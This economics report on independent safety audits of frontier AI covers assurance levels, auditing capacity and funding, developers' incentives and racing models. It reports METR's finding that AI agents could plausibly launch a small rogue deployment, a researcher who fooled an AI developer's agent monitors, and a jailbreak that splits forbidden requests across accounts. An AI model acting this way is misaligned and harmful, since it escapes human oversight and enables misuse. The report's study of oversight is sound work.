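# Incentives for independent safety auditing of frontier AI: who supplies scrutiny, who benefits and who pays

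## What independent safety audits are and how much auditing is done now

In an independent safety audit, a body outside the company that built an AI system checks the company's claims about the system's safety and how the company manages the dangers. This report covers audits of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a handful of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI train. Outside bodies have tested these models since at least 2023, mostly with the developer's agreement. A developer that agrees gives up staff time and some secrecy, and may have to delay release by a few weeks. Auditing is an economic problem as well as a technical one because the developer bears these burdens, while some of what the auditor learns also helps rival companies and the public.

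### Tests, audits and certificates

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. A developer called Larch plans to start selling a model, Larch 3, in six weeks. In its published safety policy, Larch claims that its models will not give an untrained person real help in making a dangerous virus.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. For example, an evaluator might put two hundred virology questions to Larch 3 and compare its answers with those of working virologists. An auditor goes on to judge whether the score and Larch's handling of it meet stated criteria, which may come from Larch's own policy, a law or an industry standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also makes deep access to non-public information part of its definition of an audit. Under that definition, a university team that tests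 Larch 3 through a subscription has evaluated the model but has not audited Larch.

Certification adds a formal statement, often a mark on the product, that a product meets a standard. Underwriters Laboratories certifies children's toys, electronics and many other products, and its mark appears on 22 billion products a year. Brundage and colleagues call the standards for assessing frontier AI nascent, so for now a certifier would have no settled standard to assess Larch 3 against.

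Who does the checking also matters. In a first-party check, the developer tests its own model, as when Larch's biosecurity staff run the virology test. In a second-party check, a customer with a stake in the deal does the testing, such as a hospital group that runs the test before it signs a purchase contract. In a third-party check, the tester is neither seller nor buyer. Some real cases don't fit neatly into these categories. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and a competitor is neither a customer nor a disinterested outsider. Many third-party evaluators also depend on the developer for access and sometimes for money.

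The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, says outsiders can confirm a company's safety claims, bring a method the company did not choose, and supply expertise it lacks. Brundage and colleagues also point to the developer's conflict of interest. The people who decide whether Larch 3 is too dangerous to sell work for a firm that is racing to sell it, and the firm can press its safety team to narrow a test or sign off early.

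### An audit from start to finish

Larch and its auditor first agree on the scope of the audit. A narrow scope might cover only Larch 3 and only biology, while a wide one would cover every model Larch runs, including those that only its own staff use. A finding that is correct for what the auditor examined can be wrong for the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, Larch 3 may refuse every dangerous request while a version tuned for one large customer, outside the scope, answers them. Developers and evaluators almost always set the scope in confidential contracts negotiated case by case, so a later reader often cannot tell what the audit left out.

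Auditors can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning before it answers. White-box access opens the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. Auditors may also need things that no view of the model supplies, such as training records, incident logs, minutes and interviews. A "helpful-only" model, a version without the training to refuse, is important for testing what the model knows. If the ordinary Larch 3 declines all two hundred virology questions, the tester learns that it refuses them but not how much virology it knows. An attacker who finds a way past the refusals could use that knowledge.

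The auditor then begins testing, which typically includes running private question sets, attacking the safeguards as an adversary would (red-teaming), reading documents and interviewing staff. Practical problems can disrupt this work. Evaluators face tight limits on how many queries they may send, and software faults that appear only after hours of running. Some developers change the model partway through, which invalidates the earlier results.

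The auditor then shows Larch a draft report. Larch may point out factual errors and ask the auditor to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have this chance without any influence over the conclusions. In practice, the contract determines how well the conclusions are protected from that influence.

An audit's findings may be published as a full report on the auditor's website or as a paragraph in the system card, the document a developer issues with a new model. Sometimes that paragraph does not name the evaluator. When a developer publishes a redacted document, an auditor who has read the whole text can at least tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, as the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has done.

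Larch then repairs what the auditor found, and ideally the auditor tests again. The British and American government institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Repair is logically the last step, but it usually comes before publication, so the published report can show fewer problems than the first week of testing did. A reader who wants to know what the audit achieved needs the findings from before the repair. The conclusions also go out of date, because Larch may change a filter or give the model a new tool two weeks later, and the audit then describes an earlier version of the product.

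### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of Larch could follow all these steps and still deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident a reader should be in an auditor's conclusion. The table summarizes their account. The costs are their rough estimates, made "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can catch | What may escape | Rough cost |
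|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query access to several versions of one system; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and actual practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view inside key systems; sample logs; safety documentation; staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
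| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; training data and computing records; any decision or process | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

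The levels differ most in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1 the auditor takes Larch's statements largely at face value, and an honest conclusion would be roughly that three weeks of testing found no sign that Larch 3 can reliably help with this kind of attack. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of Larch's own tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers get. At AAL-4 the auditor assumes that Larch is trying to cheat. That standard comes from arms control and was chosen with possible agreements between the United States and China in mind.

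The paper put the highest level of auditing in practice, as of December 2025, at AAL-1. By its assessment, one of the first audits to qualify was METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. Most outside testing fell short of AAL-1 because most evaluators got the same access as any paying user. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It suggests that AAL-3 might become workable in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if heavy investment begins soon. Many of its authors work for organizations that perform or promote such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They therefore know the costs but also have an interest in demand for audits, so the recommendations and dates deserve some caution.

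Practice has changed since then. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 after METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. This work examined companies rather than a single model at its launch, which is characteristic of AAL-2. However, it relied partly on the companies' own statements, as AAL-1 audits do, for instance that they had not deliberately trained their models' written reasoning to look legible. It therefore seems to fall somewhere between the two levels.

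### Costs in one place, benefits in another

Larch bears the burden of each step up the table, at least in staff time and exposure, but others share the benefits. Suppose the auditor finds that an attacker can get a forbidden answer from Larch 3 by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces and sending them from several accounts. The private value of the finding is that Larch can fix the flaw and avoid a scandal. If the finding becomes public, Larch's rivals can fix the same flaw in their own models at almost no expense, and people who have never heard of Larch are a little safer.

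Economists call an effect of this kind an externality, which is a gain or loss that a decision brings to someone who had no part in it. In what follows, a spillover is an externality of an audit. Spillovers can hurt as well as help. Brundage and colleagues recall that when a Chinese producer sold contaminated baby formula in 2008, distrust of Chinese milk spread to other producers and lasted at least a decade. Similarly, a sufficiently alarming audit of one AI company might frighten customers away from all AI companies.

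The published finding is close to a public good, because one developer's use of it leaves just as much for the next, and nobody can easily keep it from those who did not pay. If Larch instead shares the finding in confidence with five other developers, it becomes a club good, which all six can use at once but outsiders cannot use. Unlike the finding, the auditor's time cannot be shared. A team that spends three weeks on Larch 3 cannot spend those weeks on anyone else's model, and there are few such teams.

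### People and money

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception by AI models, at 15 to 20. METR appears to have grown since then, as its website in November 2026 named 25 technical staff in addition to those in operations, policy and leadership. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests for biological risks, and Transluce works on methods that look inside models. Among commercial firms, Irregular tests for security risks, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well safeguards hold up. The consulting firm Accenture joined them in September 2026, when Anthropic agreed to let Accenture staff work inside Anthropic as evaluators. That same month, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of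 the nonprofit Fathom put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Governments supply a large share of the auditing staff. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far less of both. NIST, the standards agency that houses the Center, describes its task as centred on guidelines, best practices and voluntary standards. Both governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union that considers third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

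Small teams specialise, which limits what each can vouch for. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports on guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, on the skills a proper evaluation needs, which range from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health, bias and physical safety. A model may have had outside testing for biology but not for any of these other areas.

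The sums involved were small until recently. METR received $13,603,035 in contributions in 2024 and spent $8,234,524, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which reproduces data from the organisation's tax filing. Donations made up 99.7% of its revenue, and it earned nothing from services. Palisade Research, a smaller nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, spent about $1.5 million that year, according to the tax data that Siviq displays. The UK institute's budget is about ten times METR's 2024 spending.

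Donors then became much more generous. According to METR's *Updates*, METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 14, 2026, a little over five times its contributions for all of 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, also lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 in its *Funders*.

But committed money can take years to arrive. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million in October 2024, more than all the contributions in that year's filing, so some of it must have reached the accounts in another year. If the $71 million lasts three years, that is about $24 million a year, nearly three times what METR spent in 2024. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

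At the AAL prices above, METR's entire 2024 spending would have paid for 14 to 27 audits at the lowest level, with nothing left for research. Continuous high-assurance work at five developers, at an assumed $4 million each, would cost $20 million a year and use most of the new money. METR could not simply switch to this work, because AAL-3 methods are not ready and the donations also pay for research. On these figures, though, philanthropy on the 2026 scale might pay for serious auditing of the few largest developers, but not of the whole industry.

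These amounts are small compared with the developers' own resources. Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessors have a fraction of the developers' computing budget, staff and specialised tools. The ratio can't be calculated in dollars because there is no figure for what each developer spends on testing its own models. METR's budget doesn't show the full cost of its evaluations. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free use of their models, and METR does not put a value on that access in its published account.

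### Which models had outside testing

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have the fullest public record of outside scrutiny. Between August 2025 and September 2026 METR published evaluations of GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with their developers, and reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

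Other developers appear much less often. METR lists fifteen reports on particular models since March 2023. It wrote twelve of them in partnership with either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. Google and Meta appear in the Frontier Risk Report. Brundage and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's documents often mention outside testers without naming them, and that Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent in their use of outside assessment. They knew of no case in which a third party had tested a Chinese model before release.

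The length of such a list is a poor measure of scrutiny. METR published six model evaluations in partnership with developers in 2025 and only two in the first nine months of 2026. But in those nine months it also wrote the Frontier Risk Report, investigated a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents, and reviewed two of Anthropic's risk assessments. One of its researchers also spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, which few tests through a public interface could have shown. It adds that monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once.

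SecureBio had much less time to assess GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days, but it received four and narrowed its assessment to fit. The AI Evaluator Forum says in its voluntary standard, AEF-1, that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A simple count of audits would not show the difference between SecureBio's four days on Astra and the three weeks spent inside Anthropic.

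The tally is incomplete. METR's list omits capability tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking that its 2025 progress report mentions, and no total exists for the whole field. Contracts are confidential, so the fees that commercial evaluators charge and the tests that developers turned down are mostly not public either. A useful record would give, for each engagement, the days allowed, the access, the questions in scope and who controlled the text. Evaluators that have adopted AEF-1 disclose some of this voluntarily, and SecureBio's disclosure is the source for the four-day figure.

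## When a developer gains from being audited, and how competition changes the decision

Suppose no law obliges Larch to let an auditor in. It then has to compare what an audit would bring with what it would cost. The gains are the losses Larch avoids because the auditor finds a flaw in time, plus any extra business or goodwill that comes from having passed. The costs are the auditor's fee, the delay to the release, and exposure, which covers leaked trade secrets and written findings that a journalist or a court might later read. Larch commissions the audit if

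avoided loss + gained trust > fee + delay + exposure

Competition increases both what Larch loses and what it gains from an audit. With a rival close behind, Larch loses more from each week of delay. But customers can also switch to that rival after a scandal, or if Larch can't show that its model is safe. So competition could lead to more auditing or less, depending on which effect is larger.

### Larch's sums

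Suppose the audit of Larch 3 costs $2 million and delays the release by three weeks, and each week of delay costs Larch $10 million in lost sales and market position. There is a 5% chance that the auditor finds a serious flaw that Larch's own testers missed and that Larch fixes it, avoiding a $400 million loss. That chance is worth $20 million on average. Passing also earns Larch trust worth $5 million. If exposure is zero, the audit brings Larch $25 million and costs it $32 million, so Larch declines.

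Now suppose every rival has to go through the same audit. Larch no longer falls behind while it waits, and the delay costs only $3 million a week in postponed sales. The total cost drops to $11 million, so Larch accepts, although the audit hasn't changed.

Larch could also ask for a shorter audit. The last column of the table shows a one-week audit with a 2% chance of preventing the loss. The last row is based on the assumption that the same failure would cost people outside Larch another $4 billion.

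| $ million | Three weeks, Larch alone | Three weeks, all developers | One week, Larch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 30 | 9 | 10 |
| Larch's expected loss avoided | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Trust | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Net gain to Larch | −7 | +14 | +1 |
| Outsiders' expected loss avoided | 200 | 200 | 80 |

Acting alone, Larch would buy the one-week audit but not the three-week one, even though the longer audit is worth $120 million more to outsiders. So competition can reduce the depth of audits without reducing their number. The four working days that SecureBio had for GPT-6 Astra fit this pattern, though OpenAI may have had other reasons. The three-week audit also costs society less than it costs Larch if the $7 million difference in weekly delay costs is business that moves to rivals, because the rivals gain what Larch loses.

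The fee hardly affects Larch's decision. Even with a free auditor, such as METR, the delay would cost Larch $30 million, more than the $25 million it would gain. The estimate of danger matters more. Larch would accept the three-week audit if it put the chance of avoiding the loss above 6.75% instead of at 5%. Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely, so an executive who wants to ship can easily defend an estimate low enough to justify rejecting the audit.

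The $10 million a week is also open to dispute. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that being first is sometimes worth little, because late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that holds for Larch's market and the delay costs less than about $7.7 million a week, Larch should accept the audit even when its rivals skip theirs.

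### Whether silence gives a developer away

The trust term would be much larger if customers thought worse of a developer that published no audit. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 why customers might do so. Suppose five developers each hold an honest audit report, with scores of 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and customers pay more for a higher score. If nobody publishes, customers assume every model has the average score, 58. The developers with 90, 80 and 60 therefore do better by publishing. Customers then lower their estimate of the two silent developers to 30, so the one with 40 publishes as well. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and customers can infer its low score from its silence.

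Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked for frontier AI, competition for customers would push developers to publish their audit results without any law requiring it. But unraveling depends on several conditions that the industry meets poorly.

Customers need to verify a published result and compare it with others. That is hard when most outside testing falls short of even AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, and no settled standard exists. A developer whose model did badly on cybersecurity can publish only its biology results, and a customer who doesn't know what a complete report contains won't notice that the cybersecurity results are missing.

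Publishing also has to be cheap. Suppose each point of score is worth $1 million to a developer, and the audit and its publication cost $25 million. The developers with scores of 90 and 80 still publish. The developer with 60 would net $35 million by publishing, but it can get $40 million by staying silent, because customers can't tell whether a silent developer has a score of 60, 40 or 20 and so assume the average of 40.

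Customers also have to know that the developer has a report to hide. If there were five more developers that had never been audited, with models just as varied, at least half of the silent developers would have no report to hide, and customers would value a silent developer at about 50. The developers with 40 and 20 could then hide among the unaudited. The actual situation is close to this because audit contracts are mostly confidential. A developer that fears a bad result can also avoid creating evidence by never commissioning an audit.

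Finally, customers have to notice the audit and care about what it finds. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge directly, and expect most buyers of AI to know little about the harm a system might do. Even a well-informed buyer has limited reason to care about harm to others. A hospital group will want to know whether Larch 3 invents drug doses, but it has little financial reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a virus.

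Some of these problems look fixable. A public list of which audits took place would stop developers that withhold their results from passing as unaudited, and common standards would make scores comparable. But unraveling can reveal only information that changes what customers will pay, and much of the harm that worries governments would fall on people who aren't customers.

### What a profit-seeking certifier would reveal

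Customers who can't read a report might rely on a certificate instead. In a 1999 paper, Alessandro Lizzeri asked how much a profit-maximizing certifier would reveal. In his model, a single certifier measures quality perfectly, never lies, and announces in advance its fee and what it will publish.

Suppose a model's value to customers is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million, and each developer knows its own model's value. Customers assume that a model without a certificate is worthless. The certifier earns most by charging every developer about $50 million for a certificate that shows only that the developer bought it. Every developer pays, because it would earn nothing without the certificate, so customers value a certified model at the average, $50 million. The certifier collects the whole value of the market. If it published exact scores instead, it could collect at most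 $25 million per developer on average, by charging a $50 million fee that only the half of developers with models worth more than that would pay.

In Lizzeri's model, the same suspicion of silent sellers that drives unraveling leads sellers to pay for an uninformative certificate. If some products are worse than useless, the certifier screens those out but still reveals nothing about how the rest compare. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

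METR doesn't fit this model because it has no fee to maximise. A commercial firm that became the only certifier recognised by large customers would fit it much better. Even if all its certificates were accurate, customers might learn from them only that an AI model had met a low standard.

### What racing models predict

Larch's $10 million a week was an assumption. Racing models are meant to explain where such a cost comes from and how one firm's haste affects another's. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out that model's formulas.

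Each team in the model has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. Enmity (*e*) measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of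 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster.

If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, and μ is below *e*, the average risk across *n* teams is

disaster risk = 1 − μ / (*e*(*n* + 1))

With μ at 0.5 and enmity at its maximum, the risk is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. Halving enmity lowers the two-team risk to 67%. These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts for real companies, but the finding that risk rises with more teams and more enmity matters for audits, which are one of the precautions a team in a close race would cut.

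According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, risk also rises as teams learn more about each other. This seems to be an argument against audits that publish how capable each developer's model is, because a developer with a narrow lead could learn how much safety it had to give up to stay ahead. However, the teams in the paper's model choose once and never react to what the others do.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms react and reaches the opposite conclusion about information. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below full speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. They can race at full speed or develop slowly enough to stay level with safety knowledge.

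The outcome depends on how that risk, measured as a rate over time, compares with two thresholds, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and *g* is the speed of safety progress. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, restraint cannot last, because either firm would gain by breaking away. Above 1, restraint can last and a permanent race cannot. Between the thresholds, either outcome can last, and the firms may get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid. At a risk of 0.9, for example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too.

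Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's models only when they are deployed, some time after they were built. A firm can then speed up in secret and gain a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a constant risk of 0.9, the paper's formulas give mutual restraint a value of 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival sees it at once, and its value approaches 0.417 as the lag between building and deployment grows. Cheating becomes worth more than restraint once the lag passes about 0.61 time units in the model, which don't correspond to any particular number of months.

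Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten this lag by letting an embedded evaluator, an outsider such as METR working inside the company, track internal research. Larch would then have a reason to be audited that its own calculations omit, because proof that it isn't racing could persuade its rival to slow down too. However, the evaluator would need to report on capabilities and speed, since a report on safeguards alone wouldn't be enough. The argument also assumes that the evaluator sees everything relevant, and it matters only at moderate levels of risk.

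*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a racing model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies committed to safety controls and outside audits. In the model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them would wipe out all three. In the main scenario, another month of delay would be justified under a rule binding every lab if the delay cut cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by 0.25 points. A lab racing the other two would need a cut of 8.3 points to justify the same delay. About 7.5 of those points come from the risk of losing the prize, and another 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds.

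Who wins the prize depends only on when labs arrive relative to each other. On Gan's numbers, a three-week audit of one lab would lower its chance of winning from 33.3% to about 32.2%, while the same delay for all three would leave the odds unchanged. This is why Larch's weekly cost falls when its rivals also wait. If only one lab slowed to the pace that would be best for all three together, total risk would fall only 27% as much as if all three did.

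Gan concludes that the Accord wouldn't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. If the audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same share of computing power for safety and a common limit on research, the chance would be 4.1%.

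The conclusion about speed nearly follows from the model's assumption that audits neither restrict nor delay research. Gan also takes the 75% risk from a published scenario and sets the strength of competition so that labs spend half their computing power on research. In an alternative with a 25% starting risk, the 8.3 points drop to 1.7. The model also doesn't measure how well auditors work. It is more useful as a warning that if an audit makes a developer's AI models safer, the developer can respond by developing them faster.

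### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race to develop a technology. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time.

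Playing Safe moved a player forward one step, and playing Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who got furthest won 100 units, but a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

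These payoffs made caution sensible when the risk was high. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. A player who always chose Unsafe against a Safe rival could expect about 109 units in the 10% group but only 12 in the 90% group. People in the 90% group still often chose Unsafe.

The researchers had predicted in advance that the 90% group would play more safely than the 60% group, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. A 10% group that they added later played Unsafe more than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the regression estimates and the discussion both point to more Unsafe play at 10%.

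The findings about rivals come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. In the regression planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

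The claim in the paper's title has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of Unsafe play by about a quarter in one analysis (*p* = 0.048), but the effect wasn't significant in another (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was the opposite, with a larger lead associated with more Unsafe play.

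Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Online volunteers playing for small sums are also a poor stand-in for a company's board. But the results do give some reason to expect imitation. If developers behave like the participants, seeing one developer skip an audit makes the next more likely to skip it too.

### When competition makes an audit worth buying

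Competition can also push towards safety, especially among the businesses that use AI models. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several firms that build on one provider's language model, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelled bookings costs its agency money, so an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from the others. As a result, each agency generally invests more in safety than would maximise the agencies' combined profit.

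A provider like Larch may invest too little in safety because the fees it negotiates don't capture everything its customers gain from a safer model. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and doesn't model audits, so the result suggests that business customers will press Larch about everyday errors and that Larch will receive only part of the benefit of fixing them.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that audits can raise sales by reducing customers' uncertainty. They value an investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, equal to the standard deviation of the return times the buyer's risk aversion. Suppose a hospital group with a risk aversion of 0.5 expects to gain $10 million from Larch 3, with a standard deviation of $6 million. The purchase is worth $7 million to the group. If an audit cuts the standard deviation to $4 million,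 the value rises to $8 million. If Larch could charge five such customers the full difference, it would earn the $5 million gain from trust in the original example. With more than twelve such customers, it would accept the three-week audit even if its rivals skipped theirs.

The evidence that customers behave this way is indirect. Tomei and colleagues cite research that identifies uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to businesses adopting AI. They also report that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses) to maintain sales, so these customers evidently value reassurance. But an indemnity can replace an audit, because a hospital has less need to know how likely losses are if the provider will cover them.

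Developers also compete for staff, many of whom care about safety. Fudenberg and Koh cite a 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies supporting efforts to make it possible to slow development. An audit might help a developer recruit or keep such people, but the statement is only weak evidence that they would choose an employer for its audits.

The best evidence of private demand may be that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly agreed to outside scrutiny. At least some audits must seem worthwhile to them, although some of the work has been free or very short. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which was not tied to a model's launch, suggests that a developer could avoid the largest cost in Larch's calculation, a delayed release, by inviting its auditor between launches. Larch would then accept a $2 million audit for the $5 million of trust alone, provided that exposure cost it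 less than $3 million.

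## Which parts of an audit are public goods

Suppose Larch does invite its auditor to work between launches. The audit will produce assurance about Larch 3, perhaps a finding about a flaw that competing models share, a test the auditor wrote for the job, and more experienced auditors. Two properties of each output determine how much of its value Larch can keep. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can shut outsiders out.

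*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) sorts goods into four kinds by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. Public goods, such as a stable climate, are neither. Private goods, such as an oil reserve, are both. Club goods are excludable but not rival. Common goods, such as ocean fish, are rival but not excludable, because anyone can catch the fish and each catch leaves fewer. An audit produces goods of all four kinds.

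| Output of the audit | Does use deplete it? | Can outsiders be excluded? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance about Larch 3 | No, any number of customers can rely on one report | Yes, while Larch shows the report only to chosen customers | Club good, or public good once published |
| Finding about a shared flaw | No, every developer can make the same repair | Only until someone publishes or leaks it | Club good, or public good once published |
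| Test questions | Yes, if developers train on them | Yes, if the auditor keeps them secret | Club good if secret, common good if published |
| Test method | No, any auditor can copy it | Hardly, once a description is in print | Public good |
| Auditors' time and skill | Yes, a week at Larch is a week lost to others | Yes, by contract | Private good |

Assurance is harder to classify than the table suggests, because Larch can show the report only to its customers but can't stop other people from benefiting from a safer model. Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguish AI safety, which benefits everyone, from the tools and resources that produce it, which an owner may be able to withhold.

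A method is free to copy but can be expensive to run. HELM, a set of language-model tests from Stanford, is open to anyone. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that one run on 30 models in 2022 required 20,000 hours on specialised chips and $38,000 in fees to the models' owners, even though two companies waived theirs.

Skilled people are the scarcest input to an audit. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that very few people can write questions hard enough to distinguish between the best models, because the job takes professional expertise, knowledge of how AI systems fail and skill in designing tests. Their data cover more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. On average, these professionals earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their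 main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks and rarest credentials earned 35 to 50% more. The data mix training work with evaluation, so they are evidence that these skills are scarce but don't show what it costs to hire safety auditors.

### Why a published test wears out

Suppose the auditor publishes the two hundred dangerous requests it used to test Larch 3's refusals. Developers collect training data from the web, so they may train later models on the list by accident, or a developer may do so deliberately. The next model could then refuse all two hundred requests and still answer a reworded version of one.

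Something similar has already happened to tests of knowledge. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites checks that found more than 45% overlap with training data in question-answering tests. It also cites a study in which GPT-4 supplied hidden answers from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, 57% of the time, well above chance.

Esposito and Zhang put the decay into a formula. The power of a question to tell good models from better ones is

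φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* runs from 0 for a question that no developer has seen to 1 for one that models have fully learned. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. A test's validity is the weighted sum of these powers over all its questions, and the variance of the random error in its scores is proportional to one over validity squared. So if developers fully learn half of a set of equally useful questions, validity halves and the error variance quadruples.

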